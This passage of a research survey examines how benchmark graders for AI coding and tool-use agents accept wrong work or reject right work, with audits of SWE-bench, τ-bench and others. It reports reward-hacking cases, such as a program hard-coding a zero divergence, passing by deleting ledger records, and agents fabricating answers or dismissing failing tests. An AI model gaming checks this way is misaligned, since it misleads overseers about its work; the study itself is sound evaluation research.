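The last line asks whether anything flushed the underlying stream at any point. Two models repaired the wrapper in different ways, again simplified:

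```
# Qwen3-Coder-30B
def write(self, msg):
    self._out.write(msg)
    self._out.flush()

# Devstral Small 2
def flush(self):
    if hasattr(self._out, 'flush'):
        self._out.flush()
```

With Qwen's version, the two writes in the test trigger two flushes, so the assertion holds. Gao traced the source of each flush. The table compares both repairs with the original code and the official fix. Its last two columns show the results of the follow-up tests that Qwen's patch failed.

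| Version | Official test | Flushes from the flush command | Flush command alone | Output without a flush function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | 0 | Fail | Pass |
| Official fix | Pass | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen | Pass | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| Devstral | Pass | 1 | Pass | Pass |

The official test gives the same result for Qwen's patch as for the two working patches, so no rule that uses only this result can tell Qwen's patch from the working ones.

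The trace also showed two flushes from the correct versions, where Gao had expected one. The second apparently came from Python's clean-up, which closes and flushes such a wrapper when the program has finished with it. To confirm this, Gao removed the flush command from the test and sent the writes straight to the underlying stream. The correct versions still passed, and failed only when Gao also kept the wrapper in use until after the assertion.

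Clearing the record before the flush command is therefore not quite enough. The test should also check the record immediately after the command, before the later clean-up runs. Gao chose these tasks because they might show this kind of problem, so they cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs.

Graders that look only at a final verdict have the same weakness. In a separate experiment, Gao gave two models records of completed checks and asked them to report the facts, give a verdict and stay within what the record supported. Of 128 responses, 122 were usable, and all 122 gave the correct verdict, so a grader that compared only verdicts would have given them all full marks. But 16 of them misreported facts, and another 11 claimed more than the record supported.

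In another experiment, a model given one set of instructions reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses, but gave the right verdict in only 32 of those 40. In the other eight, it declined to give a verdict.

### Checks that pass when nothing is there

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests by talking to a simulated customer and using a company's database. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

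An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored 35% on the airline tasks. Some other tasks also require a short piece of text, such as "4", to appear in the reply. An agent that prints the whole database passes those as well, and scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

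This grader correctly checks that the database is unchanged, but it doesn't test whether the agent checked the rules and answered the customer, which the task also requires. Similarly, WebArena's language-model judge accepts an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing or empty. One of their tasks gave the agent a ledger that didn't balance. The check required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category, so the agent could pass by deleting all the records. The instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the check didn't test for it.

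The fault is hard to spot in code because each line looks right. These two tests of the ledger both pass if the list of transactions is empty:

```
for t in transactions:
    assert t.category

missing = [t for t in transactions if not t.category]
assert not missing
```

A vacuous test can pass because its assertion never runs, or because the assertion runs but has nothing to find. The researchers searched their own suite of 2,811 test functions and found 14 vacuous tests. Three were security tests that still passed after the researchers removed all the tools the tests were supposed to inspect. The first version of the search program recognised only tests whose assertions never ran.

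A check can also pass wrong work because its own search leaves it nothing to examine. Another task asks for a legal document without invented court cases. The check read a file of known law reports, built a search pattern from their abbreviations, and looked up each citation that matched. An invented case cited to a law report missing from the file didn't match the pattern, so the check found no citations to reject and passed the document. Invented citations are probably more likely than real ones to name a report that isn't in the file, so the check tended to skip the citations it was meant to catch.

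A check that requires a file to exist can still accept one with no real content. In a later experiment, the researchers removed the content from 60 files but kept their structure, and their checks accepted 14 of them. Three of the faulty checks were for legal documents, and they accepted the required headings with no text beneath them. The researchers had already fixed this fault in a similar check for another kind of document, but not in these three.

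### Four guards that could not do their job

Bhardwaj and colleagues also had two AI agents audit the software that runs their tasks. The agents found four guards, or automated checks on the software itself, whose results were not useful to the developers.

The first compared a program's output with a set of expected items. Its logic was roughly this:

```
found = set(parse(output))
assert found <= expected
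```

In Python, `<=` tests whether every item in the first set also belongs to the second. If the program crashed, it printed nothing, so `found` was empty and the test passed, because an empty set is a subset of every set. The test also stored the program's exit code, which would have revealed the crash, but never checked it.

The second guard was a type checker, a tool that finds certain errors without running the code. It was set to run after the tests in an automated build, but a failing test ended the build early, so the type checker had never run and existing errors went unnoticed.

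The other two guards failed when nothing was wrong. One tested whether a change detector flagged an edit to a file that the detector is designed to ignore, so it failed every time. The other required exit code 0 on every machine, including one where the software correctly refuses to run. These false fails can hide real faults if developers get used to them and stop reading the message, because a guard that is already failing gives the same result when a real fault appears.

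### Graders that use the program's own figures

A grader may also rely on a number that the program under test supplies. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents restore old software or write engineering programs from a specification. One task is to write a program that simulates fluid flow. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and calculate the flow step by step from cell to cell.

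A 134-line program with no grid could get full marks on this task. It evaluated the exact formulas that the specification gave for the test cases. The grader also required the divergence, which shows whether the simulated fluid is wrongly appearing or disappearing and should be close to zero. The program reported a hard-coded zero. The submitted version used the wrong name for one output, but when Liu and colleagues corrected only that name in a copy, the copy passed every check.

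The three strongest models had written real solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines. But the grader did not require a solver, so the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the scores showed the models could write one. The grader could have calculated the divergence from the program's flow data. The same benchmark already made a similar check in a circuit-layout task, where it measured the wire length in the submitted design and compared it with the length the program reported.

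A test can have the same fault if it replaces part of the real environment with a stand-in. Bhardwaj and colleagues had an installer that tried to add a package to the computer's main copy of Python, which many systems forbid. Its test used a fake copy of Python that accepted every installation. The test passed, but the installer failed on those systems.

The fluid task's verifier defect was one of 28 that Liu and colleagues recorded while building and auditing ReviveBench. Of these, 24 caused false fails and only two caused false passes. The other false pass came from a tolerance, which makes sense for small numerical differences but not for proven errors. Three graders gave full marks to any program that handled at least 90% of its test designs, so with 13 designs, 12 were enough. A program that converts circuit descriptions into logic gates passed even though the grader had proved that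 one of its circuits was wrong.

The false fails often came from gaps in the specification. In one accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the stored answer, which included a scale factor the specification never defined. Other tasks required more accuracy than the prescribed method could achieve.

False passes are probably more common than the ratio of 24 to 2 implies. In all but one of the 28 cases, the researchers first blamed the model for the discrepancy and found the fault in the benchmark only when they investigated. An audit that starts from surprising failures will tend to miss wrong programs that pass.

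## How common are weak verifiers in coding-agent benchmarks?

Researchers have measured weak verifiers mostly on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real GitHub issues, because its tasks, tests and many agents' patches are public. Published figures range from about 4% to 77%. Much of that spread arises because some studies count tasks with a faulty test, while others count accepted patches that are wrong. How researchers choose their sample also tends to determine whether they find false passes or false fails.

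### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a change that a project's developers made to resolve an issue. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the change, and the grader runs tests that the developers submitted with their change. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may require details that are not in the issue and may miss mistakes that the developers did not make.

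In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks for OpenAI, with three reviewers for each task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting subset of 500 tasks. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all.

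The screening looked for overly specific tests, vague descriptions and unreliable set-ups, all of which make models score lower than they should. It did not check whether the 500 remaining tasks had tests lenient enough to pass incorrect solutions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

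The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task was to add type hints to the diagrams drawn by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the import fails and no test in the file runs.

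In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the description didn't specify. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with a single change to a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The SWE-bench task describes only one of these issues, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other kinds of faults.

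The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and those are bound to include more tasks with unfair tests. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may include more. The selection also hides false passes. If a test accepts almost anything, o3 would have passed it in most of its 64 runs, so the task would not have been audited.

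### Fixes that models had memorised

SWE-bench draws on public projects, so a model may have seen the developers' fix during training. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentions that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

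To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, over 15 turns and with varying prompts. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the developers' fix or specific details of the task description. Claude quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the new code with its line numbers. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the exercise shows that solutions leaked into training but not how much this raised any model's score.

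The leak makes narrow tests more harmful. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the pylint task, while an equally capable model that has never seen the fix may fail it. The code works, so the pass is not false, but the score depends partly on memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Its *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the group's runs use only the 484 tasks that validate on its infrastructure.

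### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI built. Pro's public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, and they require larger changes than Verified's tasks. OpenAI said it chose Pro mainly because its questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of leakage there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Other organisations also switched to Pro, including the Center for AI Safety, which describes the change to its public dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

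The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation.

This time OpenAI began with all 731 tasks. An automated filter processed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents based on its Codex model ran tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

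| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks where the main fault was a test that checks too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two totals. It sorted the faults into four main groups. The first two are overly strict tests, which it had earlier called narrow tests, and underspecified prompts, which it had called wide tests. The second new name places the fault in the task description rather than the test, which is reasonable because a benchmark's maintainers can fix the mismatch by changing either. In the third group, the prompt points the model towards the wrong behaviour. All three kinds of fault cause false fails.

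The last group, low-coverage tests, causes false passes because an incomplete fix can satisfy them. The two reviews disagreed most about this group, with the engineers finding more than twice as many cases as the other review. Reviewers can inspect failed attempts to find a test that is too strict, but they can recognise a lenient test only if they think of an input it doesn't cover.

The 30% could be too low or too high. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share may be higher. But the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged as suspicious, which may have inclined them to find fault.

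A smaller audit had reached a similar figure two months earlier. According to Noqta, a technology blog, the company Datacurve took 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, collected 789 runs by ten model configurations, and used a language model to judge whether each patch did what the task asked. The model's verdict differed from the benchmark's grade on about a third of the runs. Datacurve published the audit alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had also dropped SWE-bench Pro by the time of OpenAI's audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Scale AI released a second version of SWE-bench Pro in September 2026.

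### Accepted patches that behave differently

To estimate false passes, researchers have to start with the patches a benchmark accepted. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

Wang and colleagues first examined a shortcut in the grader. SWE-bench judges a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran every test file, excluding unreliable tests and tests of coding style, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something that worked with the developers' fix. This fault is unusually easy to fix because the missing tests already exist.

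They then built a tool called PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to discard unstable ones. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

This figure is the share of patches that behave differently from the developers' fix in at least one case, and a patch that differs may still be right. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide about the other 51. An issue often doesn't specify what should happen in an unusual case, so two sensible programmers can choose different behavior.

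If all 51 undecided patches were correct, the sample would imply that about 8.5% of accepted patches are wrong, and if none were, about 28%. Wang and colleagues estimate about 11%, which would inflate the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points. They count only the certain errors and add 23 patches that failed the developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not singled out. Later papers have sometimes quoted the 29.6% figure as the share of incorrect patches, which the study does not support.

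### Adding stronger tests

Two groups wrote new tests for the benchmark, then used them to regrade patches that agents had submitted to the public leaderboard. Both made deliberately faulty versions of the developers' fix, looked for ones that the existing tests accepted, and had a language model write tests to catch them.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) regraded 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

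*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) regraded the top ten agents whose patches were public. Its tests lowered their scores, which are percentages of all 500 tasks, by 4.2 to 9.0 points, with an average of 6.6. Together the agents lost 329 of their 3,851 accepted patches, or 8.5%, which is the figure comparable to the 19.8%.

Five agents appear in the published results of both studies, with the same original scores:

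| Agent | Original score | With Li and colleagues' tests | With Yu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

On the same benchmark and with the same agents, Yu and colleagues' tests lower scores by about twice as many points as Li and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues' tests may miss many errors, Yu and colleagues' tests may reject correct patches, or both.

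Which errors a tool finds depends heavily on how it searches. Li and colleagues ran their own tool and UTBoost, an earlier tool that adds tests, on patches from the same ten agents. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and their tool rejected 329, but only 14 patches were in both groups, so each tool missed most of what the other found. UTBoost's rejection rate also differed between studies, from about 1% of accepted patches in Yu and colleagues' comparison to about 3% when Li and colleagues reran it with GPT-5-mini.

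Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' fix and so could reject correct patches. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

Yu and colleagues' leading example is also debatable. A Django issue asks for the PostgreSQL client to pass the database password through an environment variable. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, which matters only if the configured password is something other than text, such as the integer 12345. Twenty-five patches leave out the conversion, and the new test rejects them all. Yu and colleagues call the conversion a requirement that the original test didn't check. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, and an auditor using OpenAI's categories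 might call the new test too wide. The count of false passes therefore depends on how much a programmer should infer from a short description, which more testing can't settle.

Li and colleagues also report that for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), the original tests accepted at least one of their faulty versions of the fix. This shows that the tests can miss errors, but not that agents make those particular errors, and the drop in agents' scores is far smaller. In a sample of these tasks, the most common gap was that the tests tried too few inputs.

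Harder tasks do not seem to come with better tests. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, chosen from those that at least one agent had passed. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, although the agents' scores started much lower.

The figure is higher still when the standard is whether maintainers would merge the patch. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. Maintainers can also turn down working code for reasons such as style, so this figure is not a false-pass rate.

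### Benchmarks other than SWE-bench

Zhu and colleagues, who found the defects in τ-bench and WebArena, developed an Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use such tests. It covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It also covers outcome validity, which means that a pass shows the agent solved the task, and what a benchmark's makers should report about its limits.

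*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues found flawed outcome checks in seven of the ten benchmarks they audited. That count doesn't show how many tasks are affected. WebArena's defects change its scores by a few percent, while τ-bench's let an agent that does nothing outscore one built on GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues provide counts by task. To compare automatically written verifiers with official ones, they first had to find out which official verdicts they could trust. For each task, they prepared attempts whose correctness they already knew, such as the reference solution, a no-op attempt, and a near-miss made by removing one step or altering one value. They then ran the official verifier on these attempts.

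| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepts a wrong attempt or rejects a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 | Accepts a near-miss, or cannot tell a no-op from a correct run by comparing databases |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Accepts the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 | A model acting as judge changes its verdict on identical input |
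| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 | Accepts a damaged result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 | Accepts a damaged result |

Zhang and colleagues list 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but they could test only 33. The reference solution failed the official tests on their machines for 22 of the others and produced no verdict for 10, and one environment would not build. They attribute these failures to their own set-up, not to the benchmark. Of the 33 tasks they could test, 6 had defective verifiers, so the share is 18% rather than the 9% obtained by dividing by 66.

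The altered results for those 33 tasks came from cutting the reference script short or corrupting one of its output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered results. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement, including 15 that were no different in effect from the original because the cut had removed only something like a printed message. The other 10, from 6 tasks, broke a requirement that the tests didn't check. The alterations weren't tailored to what each test examined, so a more targeted search would probably find more defects. Every verifier rejected the no-op attempt.

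Datacurve introduced the DeepSWE benchmark with its criticism of SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's makers wrote its checks by hand to accept any working implementation, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official verifiers they examined. On a third of the tasks, the checks still gave full marks to a solution with a piece missing.

For Agents' Last Exam, which includes tasks such as survival analysis and option pricing, a language model read the graders' code and proposed 723 possible defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. Of those, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Zhang and colleagues ran examples for 70 proposals and confirmed 36. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on their machines.

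In ReviveBench, by contrast, false fails far outnumbered false passes. But that audit, like OpenAI's first, mostly started from failures, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the graders wrong answers. Each method is good at finding one kind of error, so these ratios are weak evidence of which kind is more common overall.

Other researchers have deliberately attacked graders and obtained full marks on several well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. These attacks show how insecure the graders are, but they don't measure how often the graders accept wrong work from an agent that is trying to do the task.

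### What the errors do to rankings

If a grader made the same mistakes for every agent, scores would be too high or too low, but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change when one agent's wrong patches are more likely to pass than another's. Suppose agent A correctly solves 70% of the tasks and the grader accepts 20% of its wrong patches, so it scores 76%. Agent B correctly solves only 68%, but its wrong patches look more plausible and the grader accepts 30% of them, so B scores 77.6% and ranks above A.

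Dong and colleagues looked for this effect on SWE-bench Verified, using the stronger tests from SWE-ABS. Those tests reject 10.8% to 23.2% of the patches that the benchmark accepted, depending on the agent, and the rate varies between agents by more than chance would produce. The top ten agents are within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Adjacent agents in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks out of 500.

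Correcting the errors reorders the list. Among the top 30, 18 pairs of neighbours have different scores, and the stronger tests reverse 8 of them. But Dong and colleagues also deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, and this reversed about 8 pairs as well. The order of neighbours was already mostly noise, so almost any change of that size would have scrambled it.

To find out which differences are real, they went down the ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. With 500 tasks, their method can reliably detect a difference of about 6.3 points. The current top ten all fall into a single tier, as do the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of general computer use, the top agents form two tiers.

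Stronger tests did make it clearer which agents belong to the leading group, though still not how they rank within it. Of the top 30 agents, the number statistically tied with the leader fell from 23 with the original tests to five with the stronger ones.

This makes the ranking changes in the other studies less striking. When TRAE fell from first to fifth place under Yu and colleagues' tests, it was 3.2 points behind the new leader, which is well within the noise. Li and colleagues' tests left TRAE ahead of that agent. However, Dong and colleagues treat the SWE-ABS tests as correct, and they could only simulate the effect of false fails because nobody has published data on these for individual agents.

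### Comparing the estimates

The table collects the main figures. "Accepted patches" are those that passed the benchmark's original tests.

| Source | What it counts | Sample | Result | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Faulty tasks | 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that o3 often failed | 59.4% | Mostly false fails |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Broken tasks | 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 286 of them reviewed closely | 27.4% or 34.1% | Mostly false fails |
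| Datacurve, as told by Noqta | Misgraded runs | 789 runs on 30 tasks in SWE-bench Pro | About a third | Both |
| Wang and colleagues | Accepted patches that behave differently from the developers' fix | 877 patches by three agents | 29.6% | Possible false passes |
| Wang and colleagues | Accepted patches that are wrong | Extrapolated from 77 patches examined by hand | About 11% | False passes |
| Yu and colleagues | Accepted patches that fail stronger tests | 11,041 patches by 30 agents | 19.8% | False passes |
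| Li and colleagues | Accepted patches that fail stronger tests | 3,851 patches by ten agents | 8.5% (4.2 to 9.0 points per agent) | False passes |
| Li and colleagues | Tasks whose tests accept a deliberately faulty fix | All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 77% | Room for false passes |
| METR | Passing patches that maintainers would not merge | Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 | About half | Wider than grading errors |
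| Zhu and colleagues | Benchmarks with flawed outcome checks | Ten benchmarks | 7 of 10 | Both |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tasks whose tests accept a defective result | 33 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 18% | False passes |

These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The 59.4% and the 19.8% both describe SWE-bench Verified, but the first is a share of tasks that a model struggled with and the second is a share of patches that passed. The errors also bias scores in opposite directions, so adding them together would overstate the distortion of a score and hide its direction. The studies are also not independent, because seven of the rows use SWE-bench Verified and several agents appear in more than one row.

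The most useful row depends on the reader's question. For a patch that passes on a SWE-bench-style task, the studies of accepted patches suggest somewhere between an 8% and 20% chance that it is wrong. The lower end probably leaves out some errors, and the upper end probably includes some patches that a reasonable programmer would accept. For an agent that keeps failing a particular task, OpenAI's audits are more relevant, and they give good reason to read the test before blaming the agent.

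## Do agents notice when a success signal is false?

A false success signal does less harm if the agent notices that something is wrong. Researchers test how often agents notice by planting faults in their tools and recording what the agents do next. Most of these experiments use general tasks, such as booking travel or querying a database. Few involve software repair, so most of the results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

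### Errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model handles a series of user requests by calling tools. The tools act on simulated environments, including a file system, a trading account and a car's controls. In each faulty trial, one of four things went wrong:

- The call timed out.
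- The tool was no longer available.
- The tool rejected one of the call's parameters as unknown, as if a developer had renamed it.
- The call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

The first three are "loud" failures because the agent receives an explicit error. The fourth is "quiet".

Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families ran 1,920 trials, a fifth of them without a planted fault. Another model read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told which trials contained faults. Its labels matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials both labelled.

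| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |

The rates for the three kinds of error were within a point of each other, even though each calls for a different response.

Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of trials where the tool had worked properly (first row), so they would probably have complained in some of the faulty trials even without noticing the fault. If the same background rate applies there, agents noticed about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or 44%, of the wrong values and, by the same correction, 88% of the explicit errors. This rough adjustment suggests that agents missed more than half of the wrong values.

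The wrong values had little effect on the environments. Agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of these trials, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. Kraishan changed what the agent read but not the underlying data, so the harm was mostly in what the agent told the user. A falsely passing test run likewise leaves the code unchanged, but it can change what the agent says about the code and whether the agent keeps working on it.

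### Reasoning models

Each model family in the study included a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers, and an ordinary model. In 450 matched pairs of faulty trials, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no better at recovering.

Only Qwen's reasoning and ordinary models clearly differed in how often they noticed faults. The reasoning model noticed 67.5% of them and the ordinary model 84.0%. Claude's difference was significant in one analysis but not in another reasonable one. DeepSeek's difference was small, and its reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

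Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help a model more with finding another course of action than with checking a value. The measure could also explain part of the gap. It counts only what the agent wrote, so a reasoning model that spotted a fault and changed course without mentioning it would count as having missed it. The higher rate of changed actions is consistent with this.

Kraishan's result doesn't show that reasoning generally makes agents less alert, because another experiment found evidence of the opposite. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted nine kinds of fault in 30 tasks involving real files, databases and shell commands. They counted a fabrication whenever an agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer. When they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs.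 DeepSeek-V4, the only reasoning model of the four tested, had the lowest rate, at 5.5%.

### Telling the agent to check

Kraishan also tried telling agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect. Agents noticed 60.6% of quiet failures without the instruction and 59.6% with it. This test covered only the two Claude models, so other models or wordings might do better.

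An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), found that a warning could help a lot. The researchers gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which might return 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, and some did far worse than they had with no calculator. The researchers then warned the models that the tool was sometimes wrong and asked them to verify its output. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when they also reasoned step by step.

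| Model | No warning | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

Kraishan says the findings differ because Sun's models had to judge a single output, whereas the newer agents had to spot the fault in the middle of a longer task.

The tasks also differ. A model can work out (2 + 3) × 5 and compare the answers, but it can't work out a share price, so it can only notice that the price conflicts with something it saw earlier. The disclaimer also told the models that the tool could be wrong, while Kraishan's added line only asked for a check. The two strongest models in Sun's study gained just two or three points, so a warning may help less when a model already catches most of the errors it can.

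An agent can't verify a test report of "12 passed" without running the tests some other way, though it may notice that the run finished too quickly or that the number of tests has changed.

Warnings can also cause false alarms. Sun and colleagues ran a second version of the task in which the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, and half the outputs were correct. When warned, the smaller models often rejected correct outputs too. A coding agent that reacted this way would waste time investigating tests that had really passed.

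Kaynar and colleagues tested an instruction to report missing data and never make up a value. The instruction cut the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, with most of the drop coming after explicit errors. When a tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing data has no reason to think the instruction applies, because its figures did come from a tool.

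### Do agents read only the errors?

Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel, not the content of what a tool returns. This fits the similar rates for the three loud failures and the much lower rate for wrong values. It also fits the other study's results with truncated data. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was 48,750. In 91% of runs where tools returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once.

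But this conclusion is a little too strong. Kaynar and colleagues ran another experiment in which the fault always occurred at the same point and only the returned content varied. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty but valid result, and 16.0% with an explicit message that the data was unavailable. Although the empty result contained no error, its fabrication rate was much closer to the explicit message's than to the partial data's. Agents may have noticed that something was missing, or they may just have had less material to build a wrong answer from.

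The error channel alone also doesn't easily explain how the agents recovered from the outdated pyflow test command, since the exit code was 0 and only the printed text showed that no tests had run. So agents do read content, at least when it describes a failure in words. They have more trouble with content that is wrong but looks normal, such as a false "12 passed".

Agents also do not always act on explicit failures. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, found that agents usually dismissed failing results from their final tests without checking them against a baseline.

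The harm from a false signal also depends on whether later evidence contradicts it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that used a search tool to answer factual questions, scoring their answers from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 44.8 when the tool worked and 22.3 when it returned no evidence. When every search returned irrelevant text, the score fell to 4.7, so the agent would have scored higher without the tool. When early evidence was misleading but later searches could return correct pages, it scored 39.1.

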